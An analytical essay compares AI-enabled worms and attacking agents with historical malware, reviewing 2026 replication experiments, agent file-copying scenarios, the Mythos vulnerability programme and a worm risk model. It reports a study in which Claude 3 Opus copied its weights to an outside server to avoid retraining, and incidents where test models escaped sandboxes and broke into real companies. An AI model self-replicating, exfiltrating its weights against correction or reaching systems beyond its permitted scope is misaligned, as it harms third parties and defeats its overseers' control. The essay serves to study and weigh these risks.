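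A second experiment tested whether a model could get another small model running on different types of hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on 8 of 9 types, from a computer board that fits in one hand to a desktop graphics card. Conventional malware would do worst at this step, because its author has to prepare for every type of device in advance. Small models also did better when earlier copies left them notes. Their success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*).

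The third experiment came closest to a worm. Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud computers to imitate Android devices and put a worm on one of them. Of the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model, completed every step. With GLM-5.2, the worm reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven devices in the fifth.

This test is much weaker evidence than it first appears, for two reasons. The devices had a connection that required no login, so there was no break-in, and Zhou and Freeman therefore call the result an upper bound. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) also explains that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout because the devices were too small for it. GLM-5.2 installed a model with 8 billion parameters on them, and that smaller model was not capable of carrying out the spread itself.

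Zhou and Freeman expect this gap to close. They tracked how fast small models had improved and made what they call a rough estimate that one with 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Unlike the forecasts of an electronic Pearl Harbor, this one has a date and a condition that other researchers can check. The date had not arrived by early December 2026, and a small model that matches GLM-5.2 would still have to complete the whole process on real devices with real defences.

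Even then, model size would remain a problem. Models that fit on one cheap device are much smaller than 30 billion parameters, and they make elementary mistakes. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, ran a model with 1 billion parameters on a small home computer and gave it a list of three devices it could control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was one person's evening experiment, but it illustrates why the Anthropic researchers had to combine 15 boxes.

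The same Chinese report includes the research's calculation for Kimwolf, a botnet that at its peak contained more than 2 million devices, mostly cheap Android boxes and routers. In groups of 15, the devices could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model and produce a total of 80,000 tokens a second, about as much as 40 data-centre GPUs. At the speed measured in the test, the total would be only 52,000. Either way, an attacker who hijacked 2 million devices would have the computing power of a small company. A model split between different homes would probably run more slowly than in the test, where the boxes shared a local network.

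Such a network would be hard to shut down because nobody controls millions of boxes in people's living rooms, whereas a developer can close an account and a cloud company can switch off a server.

### Copying an agent's instruction files

An AI agent might spread without copying its model. Agents such as OpenClaw keep their instructions, memories and described personality in text files, and many send requests to a model on a company's servers. If an agent copied those files to a new computer and connected them to the same model, the copy would behave much like the original. *Personality self replicators*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that researchers had neglected this threat while they worried about stolen model weights.

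The post's example is Moltbunker, a project whose makers claim that AI agents can use it to copy themselves across a network of computers "without centralized gatekeepers". According to the post, Moltbunker is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but it is plausible that a working service of this type will appear within a year. An agent could then rent a computer to run on instead of breaking into one.

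This scenario is hypothetical, and its strengths and weaknesses are the opposite of those of a worm that carries its model. Text files are tiny, so the traffic would attract no attention, and the agent could use a far more capable model than any that fits on a television box. But someone has to pay for every request, and the company that runs the model can see the requests and close the account. The agent could avoid that control by switching to an open-weight model, but it would then need its own hardware to run it.

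### How fast would an AI worm spread?

Zhou and Freeman expect a worm on cheap devices to have a doubling time of days. Suppose it is three days. The growth equation that fitted Code Red and Slammer then has a *K* of 0.23 per day. For the same 75,000 vulnerable machines that Slammer had, with one infected at the start, it gives the following:

| | Slammer | AI worm with a three-day doubling time |
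|---|---|---|
| Time to infect half of the machines | 2.3 minutes | 49 days |
| Time to infect 90 percent | 2.7 minutes | 58 days |

Slammer is about 30,000 times as fast as the AI worm. More targets would slow the AI worm only a little, since reaching 2 million devices would take it 72 days, compared with 58 days for the smaller number.

Guan and colleagues' AI worm spreads slowly because it needs hundreds of requests to its model for each machine. It took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network. It would be even slower on the television boxes. If one target takes 300 requests and each answer is 500 tokens long, a group of 15 boxes would need four and a half days just to generate those answers.

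The equation leaves out people cleaning infected machines, which made no difference to Slammer but matters a great deal over two months. At 0.23 new infections per infected machine per day, the worm dies out if owners remove it within about 4.3 days on average. If they take ten days, which Air and colleagues cite as the median time companies need to detect an intruder, the worm levels off at a little over half of the machines. Owners of television boxes may never notice an infection, so it could last far longer on those devices.

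It is also uncertain whether an AI worm would grow exponentially. In the Toronto experiment, the number of infected machines rose at a steady rate at first and then slowed. The network may have been too small for exponential growth, because the copies soon had only difficult machines left to attack. Nobody has yet measured how quickly an AI worm doubles on a large network, so the doubling time of three days is only an assumption.

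### Were the experiments too easy?

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that Anthropic's experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not support the claim in the post's title. Kurtzer's reasons, as Nolan reports them, were that the researchers' own software had started the AI programs, the researchers had told the programs to spread, and the targets required no password. The Dispute Index lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, while Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw the post as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

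Kurtzer is right about the experiment with eight devices, but his point about passwords does not apply to the Palisade and Toronto studies, whose worms had to find a way in. The flaws those worms exploited were planted, but they were of common types, and the Toronto team chose them partly from CISA's list of flaws under attack. Many organisations are slow to fix the flaws on that list, so machines that have them are easy to find in real networks.

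Not every machine has a weakness that the model can use, though, and this matters more for an AI worm than for Slammer. Slammer wasted almost nothing on a machine that was not vulnerable, so it could spread even when nearly all its attempts failed. If only one machine in ten has a usable weakness, and an AI worm studies them all equally closely, each new infection takes ten times as much computing as it would if every machine had one. The worm could first use ordinary scanning software to pick out likely targets, which would reduce the waste but make the worm easier to notice. The Toronto network also let every machine contact every other. Guan and colleagues call this a worst case and think that even basic divisions within a network would have limited the worm substantially.

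The Palisade and Toronto tests also had no defenders, who could have noticed many signs of both worms. The larger Qwen model is about 119 gigabytes, which takes more than two and a half hours to send over a connection of 100 megabits per second. Running an AI model also puts a sudden, heavy load on a server's GPU. The Toronto worm reused stolen logins in a regular pattern and did not try to hide, because its makers left out concealment to avoid helping criminals. They warn that an attacker could use the same model to plan evasion. That is plausible, since attackers already use AI to rebuild malware until security products miss it, but nobody has tested whether a small model could hide while it spreads.

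Air and colleagues point out that large transfers are less suspicious in companies that move AI models around every day. These companies are also the most likely to own the GPUs that the worm needs.

Researchers have proposed two ways around the problem of model size. Zhou and Freeman suggest using smaller models, which could run on more and cheaper devices but would reason very slowly. In the Toronto team's design, only machines with GPUs hold the model and the rest send it prompts, so even a camera or an old laptop could spread the worm. Five of the 33 machines in their network were meant to have GPUs. Defenders could stop such a worm from planning further attacks by disconnecting every machine that held a model, and a few powerful machines are easier to search for than thousands of weak ones. Guan and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that the worm has no single point of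 failure and would survive the loss of any group of infected machines.

### Do models copy themselves without being told?

Kurtzer's complaint that the programs had instructions to spread applies only to the danger that an AI system will copy itself on its own initiative to escape human control. The other danger is that a criminal will release an AI worm, and the criminal will tell it to spread, just as Air and colleagues did.

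Evidence is mixed on whether AI models try to replicate spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when given access to a cluster of computers and pressured to keep a service running. In another experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests. Given an apparent chance to copy its weights to an outside server, it did so in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent without those documents. In both studies, the researchers created the situation that prompted the behaviour. The AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even though models' scores on tests of replication ability rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025.

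AI companies have given self-replication less weight in their safety policies. In 2026, Anthropic removed it from its list of abilities that would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a category for further research that does not delay a release. Air and colleagues think the risk will grow as companies train agents to work on longer tasks, because an agent that is still running is more likely to finish its task. They base this prediction on theory, and their experiments measured only whether agents could replicate themselves.

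### Outside the laboratory

Guan and colleagues state that their worm has never run outside its test network, and Saxton quotes Anthropic's researchers in October 2026 as writing that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Real incidents have involved some features of a self-replicating AI program. Shai-Hulud spread by itself but ran fixed code, and Mandiant found malware that queried a language model to avoid detection, not to spread.

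In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, during its own safety testing, Claude models that were supposed to be in a sealed environment had reached the open internet and broken into three real organisations. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that one model uploaded malware, which ran on 15 systems before it was removed. The model put harmful code on machines that nobody had meant it to reach, but this was not self-replication, because those systems had downloaded the malware and it did not contain a copy of the model.

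## Where does the comparison between malware and AI hold, and where does it fail?

People who compare AI to old viruses and worms usually argue that warnings about AI repeat the hype about viruses, that nobody could switch off a dangerous AI because nobody ever got rid of malware, or that defenders will adapt because they did before. Each argument starts from something true about the past, but it also assumes that AI systems resemble worms in a particular way, which is often untrue.

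### Three arguments from the record

The false-alarm argument runs:

1. Companies and officials predicted many computer disasters that never came or were far smaller than forecast.
2. Warnings about AI-enabled attacks come from similar sources, often with something to sell.
3. People should therefore discount those warnings heavily.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, reaches a similar conclusion. He has audited Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 to let companies and software projects use its Mythos models to find flaws in important software. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity recalls wondering whether the launch was "more of an overhyped marketing campaign". He argues from current counts rather than past scares. The security researcher Joshua Saxe does appeal to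 history in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*. He cites the American government's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s as a lesson in the harm of overregulating a technology that both attackers and defenders use.

The no-off-switch argument runs:

1. Widespread malware has survived every attempt to eradicate it.
2. An AI model is also a file that anyone can copy.
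3. Once a dangerous AI had spread, people could not switch it off.

In a 2025 podcast interview, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, dismissed the idea of turning off a superintelligent AI by asking whether anyone could turn off a computer virus or the Bitcoin network. He added that such an AI would be smarter than its opponents and would have made backups.

The adaptation argument is the most optimistic:

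1. Email filters, firewalls and automatic patches ended the wave of large worms in the 2000s.
2. Defenders can use AI as well as attackers can.
3. Defenders will therefore keep AI-enabled attacks manageable too.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University are the best-known supporters of the comparison, though they make the case about technology in general, not only malware. Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, treats AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean harmless. The essay recommends resilience, which for phishing means better email scanners and browsers, not a model that refuses to write emails. It also argues that AI often helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can probe their own systems and fix what they find before anyone attacks.

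Some security specialists agree. Ahmad (2026), in *Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat, but it doesn’t rewrite the rules*, takes the model's abilities seriously but expects familiar defences to remain the right ones. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, argues that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That wish might lead someone to believe the essay too easily, but it is not evidence that the essay is wrong. The reply's main objection is that superintelligent AI would bring much larger changes than earlier technologies did, and the history of malware cannot show whether it would.

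### Six features compared

| Feature | Conventional worm | AI worm or attacking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of attack | The author fixes it in advance | The model chooses for each machine |
| Effect of one patch | Closes the only way in, or one of a few | Removes one option among many |
| Size and computing needs | As little as 376 bytes, on any vulnerable machine | Gigabytes and a powerful chip, or a connection to a model elsewhere |
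| Cost of one more target | Almost nothing | Minutes or hours of computing |
| Who launches it | A person | A person, in every known case |
| Aims of its own | None | Disputed, with mixed evidence from laboratory tests |

Nicolas Papernot led the Toronto team that built an AI worm on a closed network. In an AFP interview, eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026), Papernot explains that a worm used to exploit a fixed set of flaws, so owners who patched those flaws were safe from it. A worm that tailors its attack to each device forces defenders to anticipate every weakness the device might have. Some of those weaknesses, such as the reused passwords and badly configured databases Papernot mentions, are not software bugs, and no manufacturer can patch them.

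The contrast is slightly overstated. The Morris worm and NotPetya both used passwords as well as software flaws, so a single patch would not have stopped either.

When an AI worm improvises, defenders cannot learn what it will try next by examining its code. Programmers at MIT and Berkeley took the Morris worm apart and had a complete list of the ways it broke into computers within two days. Someone who takes apart an AI worm finds a model and some instructions, neither of which lists the worm's next attacks. If the worm also rewrites itself, filters that recognise its code become less effective, though defenders can look for its large model file instead.

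The effort required to attack each target may turn out to matter more. Papernot gives the example of a corner coffee shop, or a rarely used laptop in someone's basement. Either might have software that is years out of date, yet no human attacker would have spent time on it. With AI, such machines become worth attacking as a way to reach more interesting ones.

Under Florêncio and Herley's inequality, an attack pays only if the chance of success times the gain exceeds the cost. Suppose that access to the coffee shop's computer is worth $300 to a criminal and that one attempt in five succeeds, so an average attempt brings in $60. A person who spends three hours on each attempt, at $40 an hour, spends $120 and loses $60. An AI agent that uses $5 of computing gains $55. The agent makes the attack profitable without a new kind of attack or any change in the shop's security.

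Measured by cost per victim, an AI agent falls between a worm and a human intruder. It costs far too much per victim to spread across the internet in ten minutes, as Slammer did, but it can do some of the intruder's work for a small fraction of the price. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) similarly argues that an advantage in speed, scale, scope or sophistication is enough to make AI agents useful to attackers, even if the agents don't outperform skilled people.

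As with the bank passwords, thieves who all chose the same targets would have to share the gains, and breaking in is only part of the crime.

### Were the warnings of 2026 inflated?

Forecasts about the Michelangelo virus were bad because nobody had measured how many computers had it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software flaws at an unprecedented rate. This claim is easier to check, because people who maintain software can see whether the reported flaws are real. Mozilla used the model to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser and fixed them all, according to Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026). Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of flaws its models find in open-source software. Each entry starts with a digital fingerprint of the finding, so that outsiders can later confirm that nobody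 altered the details.

Garrity used this ledger to criticize Anthropic. As of 2 November 2026, it listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, the programmers who look after each project. On these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the flaws reported to them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the remaining entries as 193 flaws not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn.

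The true share is higher. According to Anthropic's own page, maintainers have released fixes for 629 flaws, and Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that only 217 of those are marked "fixed" in the ledger. That makes about 12 percent. Garrity has also found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed, which is another sign that the ledger's statuses are out of date. The ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and patch quietly. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model, so neither is a neutral judge.

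Garrity's argument about quality is better supported. Anthropic (2026) reports a true positive rate of 94.2 percent, but this covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms have reviewed, out of 37,966. It also counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers see no reason to fix as true positives. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 reports from Anthropic by early November. They judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and the other six were minor. One project is a small sample, but in an analysis that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5 percent of the findings as high or critical in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that highly.

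As further evidence, Garrity found attacks on only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) reports attacks on 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws overall, or 1.3 percent. In July, Garrity concluded from figures like these that AI was helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

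This is good news about the flaws that defenders found first, but weak evidence of what attackers can do with AI. A criminal who uses a model to find a flaw doesn't report it or credit the model, so the flaw never enters Garrity's sample. And if a programme works, maintainers fix the flaws it finds before anyone attacks them, so a successful programme would produce a low rate of attack, as would a useless one.

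Figures for all software have a similar problem. Flaws that become public usually get an entry, called a CVE, in a shared international catalogue. VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November, while CVE.ICU, another counter, lists 48,150 for all of 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. The flaws credited to Anthropic are only about 0.5 percent of the total, so the increase would have happened without Glasswing. CyberScoop (2026) reports that Microsoft's July update covered 622 vulnerabilities, three times the record set in June.

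Attackers have exploited about 1.4 percent of the new total, down slightly from 1.9 percent in the first half of 2025. A steady percentage of a doubled total means twice as many exploited flaws, so this figure is weak support for the view that the danger is exaggerated. VulnCheck had recorded 495 newly exploited flaws by the end of June and 1,363 by mid-November. If it counted both in the same way, the monthly average rose from about 80 through June to about 190 afterward. Google's researchers also found a rise, which *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) puts at almost 100 percent.

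Even the percentage of published flaws that attackers exploit is doubtful. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation data, does not calculate it, because the total number of published flaws has grown partly as a result of more organisations being allowed to issue catalogue entries. Epoch AI, a research institute, thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the growth in that total, but perhaps not all of it. If the total is inflated, the share of serious flaws that attackers use could be rising while the overall percentage stays flat.

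The false-alarm argument is therefore a fair objection to parts of the Mythos announcement, especially its claims about severity, but it fails as a general rule. It also relies on a selective history, because IBM's warning about networked viruses and Nicholas Weaver's warning about very fast worms both came true. Unlike the Michelangelo forecasters, IBM and Weaver based their forecasts on measurements or on calculations from a mechanism.

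### The patching race

Attackers and defenders now both have tools that find flaws quickly, and the adaptation argument depends on defenders making better use of them. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* gives the reason for hope, which is that patching a flaw takes it away from every attacker for good, so attackers have to find a new one after each patch.

Whether fixing flaws makes a program safe depends on how many it has. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls whether bugs are sparse or dense the greatest unknown. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and its maintainers fix 80. If an attacker finds one of the original 100 at random, there is an 80% chance that it has already been fixed. If the program has 10,000 serious flaws, fixing 80 barely helps, because the chance falls below 1%.

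Attackers and defenders don't search at random, though. They increasingly use similar models, which tend to find the same flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports a growing number of independent rediscoveries. Entries marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November, although changes in how Anthropic checks the ledger may explain some of the increase. Rediscovery makes each fix more valuable and each delay more dangerous, because attackers will probably find the same flaws.

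Defenders' weak point is delay. A patch protects a computer only after people have found the flaw, confirmed it, told the maintainer, written and released a fix, and installed it. So far, AI has sped up finding flaws much more than the later steps. Anthropic pays six outside firms to confirm its findings and still describes human review as the slowest step. Of the 5,087 findings it had reported by November, 3,225 went to maintainers without that independent check, so the maintainers have to check those themselves. Attackers can skip most of this work because if an attack generated with a model fails, they can try another.

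There is still hope of clearing the backlog. Coopersmith (2026) copied the company's May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so we can compare them with the November figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
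| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The number of reported flaws tripled in just over five months, and the number of patches grew more than sixfold, so the share patched rose. This does not fit Garrity's claim that fixes have stalled. But the number of reported flaws without a known patch also grew, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

Attackers are getting faster as well. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using on or before the day of publication fell from 29 to 23 percent, and about as many as before came under attack in the first month. Most of the acceleration therefore seems to be in flaws that attackers used to take several months to exploit. Many of those have a patch,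 which also helps attackers, because they can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. According to Anthropic, much real-world harm comes from flaws like these, which are public but patched on only some devices.

Verizon found that organisations take a median of 43 days to fix the most dangerous flaws, well under the eighty days. But half take longer than 43 days, and faster patching does not help against the quarter of exploited flaws that attackers already have on the first day. In June 2026 CISA gave American federal agencies as little as three days to fix the worst flaws.

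People who find software flaws normally keep the details private for a fixed period to give the maintainer time to write a patch. From January 2027, Anthropic will cut that period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, with exceptions for software that is hard to update. Anthropic argues that the 90-day custom assumed that repairs were slow and that someone else was unlikely to find the same flaw, and that neither assumption still holds.

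A shorter disclosure deadline is sound if maintainers can keep up. If they can't, it means publishing a description of a flaw that attackers can still exploit. Anthropic acknowledges the extra pressure on maintainers and offers suggested patches with its reports, as well as free scanning for important projects. Since October, curl's maintainers have accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, so that more people can help assess and fix them.

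Some computers never get patched. Firefox updates itself, so Mozilla's 271 fixes soon reached most of its users, but nobody maintains Papernot's basement laptop or the cheap television boxes in the Anthropic replication tests. In *Anthropic Mythos*, Steve Blank, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, expects that better security at the largest companies will not reach this long tail of devices, which will stay unpatched for years. He also argues that defenders must increase their spending as fast as attackers' abilities grow, because a one-time improvement cannot keep up with exponential growth. Decades of evidence support his point about the long tail. His claim about spending assumes that attacks will keep growing exponentially, and Blank himself hopes that AI-driven defence will eventually bring a new balance.

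The adaptation argument also leaves out how attackers responded to past defensive successes. TrustedSec's *Mythos memory loss and the part infosec keeps missing* describes how firewalls protected exposed services, browser makers dropped insecure add-ons such as Flash, and Microsoft made Windows harder to exploit. Defenders usually made such changes only after years of damage, and as each change made one type of attack less profitable, attackers moved to whatever still worked, such as the small programs inside office documents.

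Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, because organisations are cautious and take time to change how they work. In security, this delay may hurt defenders. A hospital has to test a patch before installing it on the machines that run its wards, while a criminal can try a new model on the day it comes out. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether computer networks favour attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that scholars seem to lean towards the view that they do. In *Tipping the Scales*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) concludes that AI could shift the advantage either way. On that view, people have to fund and organise adaptation. The 2000s are evidence that they can do this, but not that they will do it in time.

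### Could anyone switch off an AI worm?

Conficker stayed on large numbers of machines for years, which roughly fits the premise that nobody ever eradicates malware, but Brain nearly vanished. Eradication is also the wrong test of whether a defense worked, since WannaCry's kill switch stopped most of its spread even though infected computers remained.

Whether anyone can shut off an AI model depends mainly on where it runs. A developer or cloud company can cut off a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Such a model is more persistent than any virus was, because keeping a copy is legal and antivirus software has no reason to delete it.

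But a copy of a model on a disk does nothing until someone runs it, and a capable model needs far more computing power than Conficker did, which makes it harder to hide. The argument that there is no off switch is therefore strongest for small models on neglected devices that nobody monitors and no single company controls. It would get stronger if models of a given ability kept shrinking.

In Yampolskiy's scenario, an AI makes backups and predicts what people will do to stop it, which requires aims of its own and the ability to plan for them. No virus or worm on record had either. Old worms came back after a clean-up because someone had left a machine unpatched or because their operators had sent out a new version. The history of malware therefore isn't evidence for or against this scenario, and any evidence has to come from the AI systems themselves.

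### Experiments that got out, in 1988 and 2026

Some of that evidence came from an accident in July 2026. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers over a weekend, taking tens of thousands of automated actions. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the system was its own. Models it was testing had escaped their closed environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A later Axios report was headlined *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Meta later disclosed that its models had also hacked real systems during testing.

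The news led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found the three break-ins it disclosed on 30 July. Willison (2026) quotes the company's figures of six test runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That rate depends on how many of the tests had a path to the internet, so it is not an estimate of how often AI models misbehave. The models were taking part in a hacking exercise, and their instructions described a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open, so the models reached real systems without breaking out, and they treated those systems as part of the exercise.

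The blog Unmitigated Risk compares the Morris worm with AI agents that pursue a goal in ways their developers did not foresee. July's events fit that comparison fairly well. Morris misjudged how often his worm would reinfect a machine, much as Anthropic and its partner misjudged what their test environment could reach. Both intrusions exploited weak passwords.

In other ways the worm that escaped at Xerox around 1980 is a better match than the Morris worm. Morris deliberately released his program onto other people's computers, whereas the Xerox researchers, like the AI companies, meant to keep theirs within an experiment. McKerchar (2026), in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, calls the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and thinks that security basics from the past three decades still determine how such incidents end. That view supports the adaptation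 argument, although two of the world's leading AI developers had failed to apply those basics.

Unlike both worms, which could do only what their programmers had written, the AI models received a task and worked out for themselves how to pursue it, including which outside systems might help. One of OpenAI's agents entered a third party's system because that system held information about the test the agent was trying to pass.

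That is not evidence that the models had goals of their own. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* concludes that the models at both companies stayed focused on their assigned tests. People had launched them, as Papernot stresses about AI worms, and there is no report that any of them copied itself. But pursuing an assigned goal led them into systems nobody had intended them to reach, so a program can cause trouble without goals of its own. The companies had also switched off their public models' safeguards to measure what the models could do. Anthropic believes those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

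During part of its run, one of Anthropic's three models recorded that it was in an account with no connection to the exercise and stopped the attack. No earlier worm could have done that unless its author had foreseen the situation and written a rule for it. Developers can also train for this kind of restraint. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, finds more flaws than its predecessor but escapes from test environments less often (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). That result comes from the company's own controlled tests, and the model may behave differently elsewhere.

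People noticed the Morris worm within hours. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, but the company didn't find it until it reviewed its records in July. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

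## How can past attacks be used to size AI risk and choose measures?

Past worms give rough figures for how often destructive worms appear and how much they cost. Halstead and Righetti combined those figures with the judgement of security experts and forecasters. They estimated that if AI let many ordinary hackers write elite exploits, expected damage from worms would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. That estimate covers one narrow kind of attack, and some security specialists object to planning around any single scenario.

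### Movie plots and rare disasters

*Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* (Schneier, 2005) is the best-known version of this objection. After 11 September 2001, American authorities banned small blades from aircraft, and after a man hid a bomb in his shoes, they made passengers take theirs off. Schneier argued that such measures work only if officials guess the next attack correctly. If they spend billions guarding the subway and terrorists bomb a bus, they have wasted the money and may have caused the terrorists to choose the bus.

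Schneier wanted governments to spend more on investigation, which can stop attackers whatever they are planning, and on emergency response, which reduces the harm from any attack. He thought officials preferred measures against specific threats because voters can see them and because, after an attack, everyone asks why nobody protected that target. A 2009 essay in Schneier's *Entries Tagged "movie-plot threats"* defines a movie-plot threat as "an overly specific attack scenario". *Movie-Plot Threats in the Guardian* extends the argument from terrorism to "any rare risk in the news".

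The argument also applies fairly well to worms. A hospital that spends its whole security budget on closing one file-sharing flaw gains nothing if the next worm arrives through a supplier. Backups that a worm cannot reach, and staff who can work on paper, help whether the worm comes through the flaw or the supplier.

The usual reply is that a rare event can be costly enough to outweigh all the common ones. Expected loss is probability times damage, so a 1 percent yearly chance of a $100 billion worm costs as much on average as a $1 billion worm every year. In a more extreme case from Halstead and Righetti's survey, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that total damage from data-damaging worms in 2026 would be between $100 million and $1 billion, and a 0.095 percent chance that it would be between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. The lower range adds at most $200 million to the expected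 loss, while the higher range adds at least $950 million.

The arithmetic in this reply is correct, but the answer depends on the probability, which is the number people know least about. Nobody has data that could distinguish a 0.095 percent chance from a 0.01 percent chance, and the second would cut that $950 million to $100 million. A cinematic scenario can therefore dominate a calculation just because someone assigned a small probability to a huge loss. It is safer to estimate the risk from a broad class of events, which can be checked against past cases, and to favour measures that would still help if the details turned out differently. Halstead and Righetti partly do this by specifying the type of worm and exploit, but not the flaw, the victim or the attacker.

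### The risk model step by step

Halstead and Righetti's model has three inputs: how capable attackers are, how willing they are, and how much damage a worm would do.

1. Sort attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states.
2. For each class, estimate capability, the chance that a member picked at random could build a data-damaging worm within a year. This includes building the elite exploit.
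3. Estimate willingness, the chance that at least one member of the class would release such a worm within the year if able to.
4. Multiply the two to get *p*, the chance that the class carries out an attack that year.
5. Combine the classes. The chance that a class does not attack is (1 − *p*), and multiplying these together (written ∏) gives the chance that no class attacks. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least one attack.
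6. Multiply by the damage from one worm.
7. Do this with and without the new AI capability, and subtract the second result, the baseline, from the first.

In one line:

added expected damage = (1 − ∏(1 − *p*)) × damage − baseline

The table shows Halstead and Righetti's own middle estimates without further AI progress. The last column multiplies the other three.

| Class | Can build an elite exploit | Can do the rest | At least one is willing | *p* |
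|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Professional hackers working alone | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Groups of about ten, such as criminal gangs | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| The most capable states | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

Together these rows imply a 4.2 percent chance of an attack in a given year. If a worm does $10 billion of damage, the expected loss is about $420 million a year. Past attacks suggest a higher rate. Two data-damaging worms have caused at least $1 billion of damage since 2009, which Halstead and Righetti convert to about 13 percent a year. But two events are too few to establish the rate, and both followed an unusual leak of NSA tools.

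The table also shows that AI could matter because the people most willing to release a worm are the least able to build one. If AI let a quarter of lone professionals build elite exploits and changed nothing else, their *p* would rise from 0.007 to 1.7 percent, the total would rise to 5.8 percent, and the expected loss would grow by about $160 million. If AI also made the remaining steps as easy for them as they are for a state, their *p* would be 21 percent, the total 25 percent, and the added loss about $2 billion. Most of that added loss depends on AI helping with the remaining steps. Halstead and Righetti think a model that is good at exploits would probably be good at those steps too, since both depend on general coding ability.

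The damage figure matters at least as much. Halstead and Righetti use an upper limit of $150 billion, fifteen times the figure in these examples, based on insurers' scenarios and the worst case for 2017. They do not set it higher because Windows has become harder to attack since then and modern security software can detect a machine that suddenly starts contacting thousands of others.

### Why ten times the attackers is not ten times the loss

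The model handles the number of attackers awkwardly. Its estimate of willingness depends on how many people are in a class, but its estimate of capability is for one member picked at random. Survey respondents thought there were 10,000 to 100,000 professional hackers working alone. If a quarter of them could build elite exploits, that would be 2,500 to 25,000 people, and only one would need to be willing and able to carry out the rest of the attack. Halstead and Righetti write that, in retrospect, a separate input for the number of attackers might have been better.

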